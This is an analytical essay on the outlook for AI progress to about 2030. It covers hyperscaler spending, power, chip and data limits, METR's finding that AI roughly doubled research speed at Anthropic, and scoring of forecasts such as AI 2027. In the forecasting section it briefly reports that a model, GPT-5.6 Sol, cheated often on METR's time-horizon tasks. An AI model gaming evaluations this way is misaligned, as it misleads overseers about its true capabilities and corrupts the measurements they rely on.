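Of the nine historical trends, only transistor counts clearly had paying customers, a metric those customers cared about, physical room to grow and an industry ready to make the next version. AI in late 2026 has the customers and the industry. Its metrics work well for some kinds of work and badly for others, and training compute can probably keep growing at its recent pace only until about 2030. AI also now does a large part of the research that improves it, an advantage that transistors had only weakly.

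### Who is paying, and for how long?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital goods in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They plan to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year. That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*), or growth of about 1.7-fold a year. Not all of this spending is for AI, but most of the increase is.

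Sales are growing quickly too. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the leading AI developers' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, cloud revenue rose 103% from a year earlier at Google, 48% at Microsoft and 39% at Amazon, according to *北美云厂商资本开支暴增 AI基建链迎来强催化* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site 中财网. Some of that cloud revenue comes from AI developers who pay partly with investors' money, so it overstates what final customers spend.

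Chipmakers could pay for the research that Moore's law required because their sales grew faster than the research effort. AI developers may be in a similar position. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Developers' revenue has been growing faster than that, but revenue started from a much smaller base, and investors still cover the gap between revenue and spending.

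The companies that build the data centres are under more strain. According to a broker's note in 中金在线's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS* (2026), Microsoft was the only one of the four whose operating cash flow covered its capital spending in the third quarter. Their combined operating cash flow had grown only about 10% in a year. If their capital spending kept growing 1.7-fold a year, it would exceed $6 trillion in 2030, about 5% of what the world produces today. Spending growth will therefore almost certainly slow within a few years, even if customers stay happy.

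### Does progress on checkable work carry over?

AI is best at work that a program can check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher tentatively estimates that by March 2026 the 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks was between a month and several years. The horizon on the research tasks that OpenAI's staff give their agents was roughly two hours in October. A working month is about 170 hours, so the two estimates differ at least 75-fold. The comparison is loose because the Redwood estimate lets the AI spend as much as a human would cost, but the gap still suggests that ease of checking matters a great deal.

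AI is also improving at loosely specified work. On Anthropic's least clearly specified coding tasks, its models succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. But someone still had to decide what the task was, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes large remaining gaps in judgement about which goals to pursue.

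The most visible numbers can be misleading. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

The recent acceleration also came from a method that suits tasks whose answers can be checked. Epoch AI finds that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, have improved two to three times as fast as other models. Its measures are mostly benchmarks with definite answers, so they can't show whether judgement has improved as fast. If judgement improves slowly, it will increasingly limit what faster coding can achieve, much as slow memory limited fast processors in the 1990s.

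### Power, chips, data and time

Training compute has grown faster than nearly everything else people have tried to build quickly. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that it was growing about fourfold a year, compared with peak rates of twofold for mobile phones, 1.5-fold for solar installations and 3.3-fold for genome sequencing. The study also estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow by 2030. The last column shows how much longer fourfold growth could continue if power were not a limit.

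| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 (operations) | Additional time |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ | |
| Chip manufacture | 9 × 10²⁹ | 1.1 years |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ | 1.7 years |
| Delays within the run | 3 × 10³¹ | 3.6 years |

These are middle estimates with wide, overlapping ranges. Power is the tightest limit, but removing it would give developers only about another year before they ran short of chips.

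In 2025, developers were using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a single model. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* puts the limit at 2 × 10²⁹, which is 2,000 times that, or 11 doublings. Training compute has recently doubled every five months, and at that rate it would reach the limit in just under five years, around 2030.

**Electricity.** OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 gigawatts would mean growing 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Larger sites take longer to build. xAI finished its 300-megawatt Colossus site in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a lead time of four to five years for Meta's Hyperion, which will draw more than 1,500 megawatts. Microsoft has already cut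 its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald.

**Chips.** Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This fits the spending figures, since spending has grown 1.7-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.5-fold, which together give about 2.5-fold. But the compute used to train leading models has been growing fivefold a year. At these rates, the largest training run's share of the world's AI computing power doubles every year, so a share of 2% would become 64% in five years. Growth in training compute will therefore have to slow towards that of the chip supply. At 2.5-fold a year, the hundredfold increase in compute that halves a language model's reducible error would take five years instead of just under three.

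**Data.** Data is unlikely to stop progress before power does, but this depends on how well repeated and synthetic data work. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text, which developers would exhaust between 2026 and 2032. That is 214 times as much as the 2022 model in the previous section trained on. Because model size should grow in step with data, training on all of it once would take 214², or about 46,000, times as much compute. That is 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, which is below the power limit. If developers can use each text four times with little loss, the total rises to 4.3 × 10²⁹, which is above the limit. Images, video and text written by models add more data.

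**Time.** Developers can get more compute from the same chips by training for longer, but only up to a point. Suppose a run uses the chips and algorithms available when it starts, and that these together improve at rate g. Starting L years before the release date gives L years of training with technology that is worse by a factor of e^(−gL). The useful compute is then proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

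which is largest when L = 1/g. If chips improve 1.5-fold and algorithms threefold a year, g is 1.5 and the best length is eight months. Anyone who trains for longer will lose to a rival who starts later. Within a run, each step also has to wait for the one before, and signals take time to travel between chips, but this limit is the furthest away of the four.

For the next few years, the scarcest physical input is probably finished data centers with enough electricity. After that, the constraint may be funding for them.

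### What AI takes from older industries

AI developers started with a supply chain that other customers had already paid for. The chips were originally developed for video games, the factories had grown by making chips for phones and computers, and cloud companies already had data centres and business customers. A new model reaches users over the internet on devices they already own. Software engineers had also written huge numbers of automatic tests for their programs, which turned out to be good training material.

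AI chip production can expand very quickly. Broadcom, which helps Google make its own AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the quarter before. Because the newer chips were also more powerful, Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power Broadcom shipped doubled from one quarter to the next.

But AI is also exposed to the chip industry's problems. Only three companies still make leading-edge chips, and the cost of a transistor has stopped falling. Part of the recent gain came from using fewer digits per number. Nvidia's chips have gone from 32-bit to 4-bit arithmetic, which is three halvings, and at most two more are possible. In 1975, Moore saw a similar source of gains, which he called "cleverness", running out.

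### Transistors, clock speed or fusion?

Moore predicted the slowdown of the late 1970s by splitting past growth into its causes and asking which could continue. We can do roughly the same for AI. Effective compute has been growing about 15-fold a year, which comes from multiplying a 3.4-fold rise in spending, a 1.5-fold rise in performance per dollar and a threefold gain from better algorithms.

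| Growth in spending on the largest runs | Growth in effective compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold a year, as recently | 15-fold | 3.1 months |
| 1.7-fold, like tech companies' capital spending | 7.7-fold | 4.1 months |
| none | 4.5-fold | 5.5 months |

On these figures, AI would follow the pattern of transistor density, with growth that slows but remains exponential and very fast. The table is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that many improvements help mainly in large models.

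AI has already had something like the clock-speed stall. In early 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model that disappointed many people. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how developers had reportedly stopped seeing enough return from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Yet progress on broader measures of ability sped up, because developers had also started using compute to train models to reason. A forecaster who tracked only the size of pretraining runs would have concluded that AI was stalling. Unlike clock speed, this trend may resume. The Redwood Research estimate came with a forecast that pretraining would grow substantially in 2026 and bring large returns.

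The time horizon could be the next metric to stop, because it may become too expensive to measure. At tenfold growth a year, a horizon of 16 hours becomes 1,600 hours in two years, which is most of a working year. Paying one person $100 an hour to complete a single task of that length would cost $160,000, and METR's method needs many tasks and several people. Kinniment and colleagues already say that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

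Longer construction times and negative cash flow are the best evidence that AI could stall as fusion did when its next machine became too expensive and too slow to build. But a data centre can serve existing customers even if the next model falls short, whereas a fusion experiment that missed its target produced nothing to sell. Several companies are also building at once, so one delayed site can't hold up the whole field as ITER did. If investors lost patience, AI would more likely slow down for some years than go thirty years without a new record.

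Current evidence suggests that AI as a whole resembles transistor counts, which kept growing exponentially for decades, while individual AI metrics resemble clock speeds, which levelled off. The comparison with fusion, where progress slowed as the next machine became more expensive, becomes more plausible towards 2030, when the next step in AI might cost trillions of dollars.

### A technology that speeds up its own research

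Older technologies contributed only a little to their own improvement. Chip designers use demanding software that runs faster on better chips, but *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* notes that this feedback never led to runaway progress. Chipmakers still needed more and more researchers just to keep improving chips at the same pace.

In AI this feedback may now be much stronger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study so far. Over eleven weeks, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people interviewed some fifteen staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About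 Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the estimates:

| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's models on a capability index | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The difference between 1.9 and 1.4 matters. METR suggests that earlier scores may have understated the ability of Anthropic's models, which would make part of the acceleration an artefact. Todd had similarly pointed out in May that Anthropic had been behind on such an index and might have caught up. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

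METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace of progress doubled, 80% of the increase would be due to AI, and without AI the pace would have been 1.2 times what it was before. AI would therefore have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). If we use the 1.4-fold acceleration for all developers instead of a doubling, the factor is only about 1.3.

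Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help competitors. METR took no payment, but it depended on Anthropic for access. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but the analysis behind that finding is among the redacted parts. That analysis is crucial because previous exponentials ended at bottlenecks.

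Anthropic's numbers broadly agree with METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold in July.

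If overall progress has doubled, AI must be helping researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning. (She works at METR but not on this assessment.)

1. Progress comes from more compute and from better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to account for the whole acceleration, so they must improve two to three times as fast.
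2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, discoveries are proportional to √(work × compute). With the same compute, work has to increase by the square of the speed-up, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for this, she arrives at about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from AI. By Amdahl's formula, even a tenfold gain would require that at most 10% of a researcher's original working time went to things AI doesn't speed up, including judgement, meetings and waiting for decisions. Since Anthropic sees large gaps in its models' judgement, either judgement takes up very little of its researchers' time or the real gain is smaller.

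The index could also be misleading. At the growth rates in the previous section, doubling the pace of effective compute would raise its growth from 15-fold to 225-fold a year. If compute itself still grew fivefold, algorithms would have to improve 45-fold a year instead of threefold. That may be happening, but it is at least as likely that points on the index have become easier to gain.

### Can the speed-up compound?

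Research that runs twice as fast isn't necessarily getting faster all the time. Suppose one doubling of AI ability takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the last. The total time for any number of doublings is then less than

4 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 20 months

so ability would in theory become infinite within two years. If each doubling took 20% longer instead, progress would slow down in spite of the feedback.

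Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that even explosive growth needs every delay in the cycle of AI improving AI to shrink towards zero. The outcome depends largely on how long each cycle takes. If training and testing a new model always took at least two months, and each new model doubled ability, growth would settle into an ordinary exponential with a two-month doubling time, which would still be much faster than anything in the historical record.

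Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In the simplest model, if the loop has a fifth of the strength it needs, an initial 10% gain leads to a further 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, for a total of 12.5%. Writing in September, Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration. For one company, METR's findings weaken that part of his case, but one year's rise in speed isn't enough to tell whether another will follow. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, within a year. That extrapolation requires the effect to compound, and nobody has yet observed compounding for long enough to measure it.

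Two economists complain in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) that people mean different things by recursive self-improvement, the usual name for AI improving AI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life". So AI is greatly helping people improve AI, but it is not yet improving itself without them. At a July 2025 workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, experts disagreed about whether full automation would bring rapid acceleration.

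The loop gives people a reason to stop the trend on purpose, as few older technologies did. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprints a statement from leaders of AI companies saying that society "may need the option to buy time". Competition makes this difficult. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has said it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. The American ban on supersonic flight over land shows that a government can block a technology's progress for fifty years, but few airlines were fighting that ban.

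### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will transform the economy over decades and could matter as much as electricity. They say that new methods, useful products and widespread adoption each move at their own speed, and that the later stages are slow. A hospital or a bank has to find out where a system fails, change its procedures and satisfy regulators, and a better benchmark score does little to speed this up.

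The time horizon METR measures can double every few months while most workplaces change slowly, just as solar modules got cheaper faster than the electricity from finished installations.

Narayanan applied the argument to AI research itself in September 2026, using software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects the same in research because people will still have to do the work between tasks, such as deciding what is worth trying. He also worries that researchers who use similar models will end up with similar ideas.

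METR's assessment is the strongest evidence against that forecast so far. If it is right, AI has sped up the progress of the models themselves, not just the writing of code. But AI laboratories probably face the least friction in adopting AI, because their staff built the tools, can test an idea in days and need no regulator's permission to change how they work. Twofold acceleration there is weak evidence of how quickly a hospital will change. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, allows that a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement could break his framework, but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

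AI revenue grew about 15-fold over 2024 and 2025, which is harder to reconcile with slow adoption. Customers may be paying for trials that they will later abandon, or the usually slow stages of adoption may be faster this time. The speed of adoption also affects the capability trend, because the next data centres depend on future sales. If adoption takes decades, the companies now spending $720 billion a year will have trouble justifying the trillions that the current trend would soon require.

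## How far ahead can an AI trend be extended?

Since 2021, people have made forecasts of AI progress with specific numbers and dates, and enough of those dates have passed to score the forecasts. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests with definite answers, but the dates predicted for changes to jobs and daily work have more often been too early.

### A forecast that aged in a month

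On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra published her predictions for the year. The best model METR had measured by then had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled slightly less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate they would reach a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra suspected that growth had sped up, so she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a value between 15 and 40 hours.

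In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, half of Cotra's median forecast. The margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its low end was barely above the old record. But the estimate was more than double that of the previous record holder, released two and a half months earlier, and most of the year remained. Opus 4.6 had also solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once. In March Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by December.

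Her colleagues at METR had been cautious too. In an informal poll in late 2025, they gave, on average, a 29% chance that the horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026.

These forecasts are hard to score because METR's old test has too few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated so often in June, METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

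As a rough check, extending February's figure of 12 hours to the end of the year, eleven months later, gives about 100 hours at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months. That agrees with Cotra's March guess. Even the old doubling time of seven months gives 36 hours, so her January median was probably too low on either trend.

### Scoring AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional company automates its own programming early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario is unusually easy to score because it gives numbers and dates.

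The AI Futures Project grades the AI 2027 scenario by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. If a model in the scenario gains 20 points on a test in six months and real models take eight months, progress is running at 75% of the predicted pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65% for the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025. By August 2026, the group's estimate had risen to between 70 and 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them.

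| AI 2027's prediction | For | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs | August 2025 | about 75% |
| 80% time horizon of about four hours | end of 2025 | 25 minutes in August 2025 |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | late 2025 | 0 to 2 months ahead |
| Leading company's revenue | early 2026 | ahead of the prediction |
| China brings its AI companies together in one national effort | mid-2026 | no public sign of it |
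| How much AI speeds up AI progress | November 2026 | about five months ahead, if METR is right |

The two shortfalls in the first rows come from commenters in a LessWrong forum thread, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). At the time, the shortfalls looked like strong evidence against the scenario.

The last row was the biggest surprise. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the 1.7-fold speed-up implied by METR's findings at Anthropic puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the group's model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%, even with its most aggressive settings. Progress had trailed the scenario on most benchmarks, but it then apparently moved ahead on the speed-up that those benchmarks were supposed to help predict.

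That lead depends on one company and on evidence the public can't see. It would probably disappear at the lower end of METR's range. Naam also finds the scenario's 80% time horizons more than 100 times too long compared with the internal figures from OpenAI and Google. His comparison has the problems described earlier, such as tasks that nobody could complete, but these are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

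FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff studied the scenario's models before publication, expected everything to take longer than the scenario predicted. A year later, one of its forecasters wrote that many specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

### Did experts and skilled forecasters err high or low?

In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a tournament in which skilled forecasters predicted AI scores on four tests a year ahead. At the time, the best model solved about 7% of a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected 13% by June 2022, but the best model solved 50%. They also underestimated progress on an exam covering 57 subjects, and overestimated it on only one test, which measured whether image-recognition programs could withstand deliberately altered pictures.

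The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, in which participants estimated the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, put it at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42.

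More recent forecasts show the same order. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts came closer but were still too low. Todd's own forecasts for the end of 2026, which assumed that trends would continue, were also too low. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and he suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

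*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the institute's panel expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than it had expected nine months earlier.

Forecasts that erred in the other direction, by expecting too much of AI, were mostly about work. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by August, and only the Olympiad medal came true. The other four predicted that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site collects the loudest claims it can find, so the 20% success rate is weaker evidence against AI forecasting than it appears. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review by an investor, graded ten of its own predictions from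 2025 and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

People may underestimate AI test scores and overestimate changes at work, but the difference could also come from who made the forecasts. Tournaments mostly asked careful forecasters about test scores, while executives with products to sell made many of the claims about work. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to ask both groups both kinds of question.

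### One year and three years ahead

The last conventional estimate of the horizon, 12 hours in February 2026, is a reasonable starting point. Over three years, the horizon would grow 35-fold if it doubled every seven months and about 1,000-fold if it doubled every 3.6 months.

The random-walk formula of Farmer and Lafond, which the hindcasts tested on falling costs, can supply an error band. The squared errors in those hindcasts were about twice as large as the simple formula predicted, so it makes sense to double it:

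variance of the error = 2 × K² × (τ + τ²/m)

τ is the number of years ahead, m is the length of the record in years, and K is the size of a typical yearly shock. The seven-month figure came from about six years of models, so m is 6. The faster rate appears mainly in models from about the last two years, so m is 2.

K is harder to choose. The logarithm of the horizon grew by about 1.4 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, and the latest estimate implies 2.3 a year. The standard deviation of these three numbers is about 0.5, which as a shock means a factor of 1.6 in either direction. With K at 0.5, the formula gives:

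| Forecast | Doubling time | Middle | 68% range | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | 7 months | 39 hours | 18 to 85 | 9 to 180 |
| February 2027 | 3.6 months | 120 hours | 51 to 290 | 22 to 660 |
| February 2029 | 7 months | 420 hours | 95 to 1,900 | 22 to 8,000 |
| February 2029 | 3.6 months | 12,000 hours | 1,800 to 85,000 | 280 to 550,000 |

At about 2,000 hours per working year, the fast trend's middle forecast for 2029 is six years of work, with a 95% range from seven weeks to more than 270 years.

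Much of that width comes from the short record. With two years of data, the bracket in the formula for a three-year forecast is 3 + 9/2, or 7.5, and more than half of it comes from not knowing the true growth rate. With 33 years of data, as for solar modules, the bracket would be 3.3, and one standard deviation would mean a factor of 3.6 instead of 6.9.

The ranges also assume the 12-hour figure is exact. Including METR's margin of error widens the one-year range on the slow trend from a factor of 4.5 in either direction to a factor of about 7. That margin matters less three years out, when most of the uncertainty comes from the growth rate.

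The choice of trend affects the forecast as much as anything in the formula does. The two middle forecasts for 2029 differ by a factor of 29, and their 68% ranges barely overlap.

### Where AI may not fit the formula

The formula assumes that growth varies randomly around a fixed rate. The three yearly figures used to set K rise steadily, which looks more like a changing rate than random shocks. If AI speeds up its own development, growth will get faster as AI improves. The formula doesn't allow for this, so the top of each range would be too low. If developers run short of chips or money, the whole range would be too high.

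Farmer and Lafond also studied product costs, which anyone can measure in dollars, whereas the time horizon changes when METR changes its methods. In March 2026, METR fixed a modelling mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but those of early models by less, so the trend's slope changed as well as its level. ErnestScribbler finds that counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%.

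The same proportional increase in time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found for shorter tasks. Nobody knows how hard it is to go from a horizon of 100 hours to one of 1,000.

Cotra suspects that the time-horizon measure breaks down for very long tasks. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to split among several people, but a year-long project usually consists of smaller jobs. Once agents reliably complete 80-hour tasks, teams of them might be able to handle projects of almost any length, with some agents planning and others completing the parts. The horizon would then rise sharply without a matching rise in ability. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

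### When will AI cross a threshold?

Forecasting a threshold, such as the date when AI can do a company's research without people, takes a second guess. The forecaster has to say where on the trend line the threshold lies:

months until the threshold = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

Suppose the current 80% horizon is one hour, and a company can automate all its programming once the horizon reaches 2,000 hours. That takes 11 doublings, or 39 months at the fast rate and 77 at the slow one. Tripling the requirement to 6,000 hours adds only six months at the fast rate and 11 at the slow one. Kurzweil likewise argued that large errors in his estimates of the brain would change his predicted dates only slightly. This argument works only while growth stays fast.

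*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. The main reasons were that he cut his requirement from three years of work to one after seeing Opus 4.6, and shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

The group doubts that any particular horizon marks the threshold, so in August it gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers instead. Kokotajlo's best guess was that AI doubled their speed and that programmers would become unnecessary once it multiplied their speed by 20. He assumed that the gain, meaning the multiple minus 1, doubles every five months. The gain would then take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which gives spring 2028. If the present multiple is only 1.04, roughly his lower bound, it would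 take 44 months, so a small disagreement about the present speed-up moves the date by almost two years.

In November, METR's findings led Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecasts forward again. They all now think AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on METR's findings or on Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

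A metric can average over strengths and weaknesses, but full automation needs every essential skill. Suppose research requires five skills, and each has an 80% chance of being ready by some date. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five are ready is only 33%. The skills probably improve together, so the true probability is somewhere between 33% and 80%.

Tests in late 2026 show this gap between metric and threshold. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than an earlier Anthropic model on checkable tasks, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capability index.

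Some forecasts don't define the threshold they predict. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the State of AI Report predicts "AGI 2027" without saying what artificial general intelligence is. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel defines it as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times what a human would cost, and its median date is 2050. Without the report's definition, readers can't tell how much of the 23-year difference is disagreement about progress.

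### Seven months or 3.6?

The long trend is based on more data, and in the hindcasts, forecasts from longer records were better. In any noisy series, some stretch will look fast by chance, and a forecaster who extends that stretch treats the chance variation as part of the trend.

The fast period began around when developers started to expand reinforcement learning, which gives another reason to expect the fast growth to end. This training used little compute at first, so developers could multiply it many times without greatly increasing total compute. Once it takes up a large share of the total, it can grow only about as fast as the total does. The horizon could then return to its old growth rate, but it would stay above its old trend line. After two years of doubling every 3.6 months, it would be about nine times as high as the old rate would have made it, a lead equal to nearly two years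 of growth at the old rate.

The recent trend has produced better forecasts than the trend over the whole record. Extending GPT-5's August 2025 horizon by six months gives 4.2 hours at Greenblatt's doubling time for the whole record, 210 days, and 5.8 hours at his faster rate for 2025. Opus 4.6 then came out at 12 hours, with a margin of error whose lower end was still above the slower forecast. This is only one comparison, and METR changed its tasks in between. Expecting a jump has also failed before, as when Greenblatt thought an 8-hour horizon by August 2025 was plausible.

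METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, which also favours the recent rate. The company's capability index went from gaining about 15 points a year to about 29, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026).

The arguments for a slowdown mostly concern later years. Chip supply, electricity and cash flow will probably limit growth in training compute before 2030, but companies have already ordered or built much of what they will use in 2027. Naam's evidence from OpenAI and Google could mean that progress on real work has already slowed. It could also mean that benchmark scores have become a worse measure of performance on real work, in which case the benchmark trend could still continue.

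The recent, faster rate therefore seems better for a forecast one year ahead, with a range wide enough to include what the older, slower rate would give. For a forecast three years ahead, a reasonable compromise is to use the faster rate for the first year and the slower rate for the next two. That gives about 1,300 hours, or eight months of work, in February 2029, though the true value could easily be ten times higher or lower.

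The formula also suggests how far ahead to extend each trend. Uncertainty about the growth rate becomes the main source of error after about two years for the fast trend and about six years for the long one. Within those six years, developers will probably reach the limits on compute expected around 2030.
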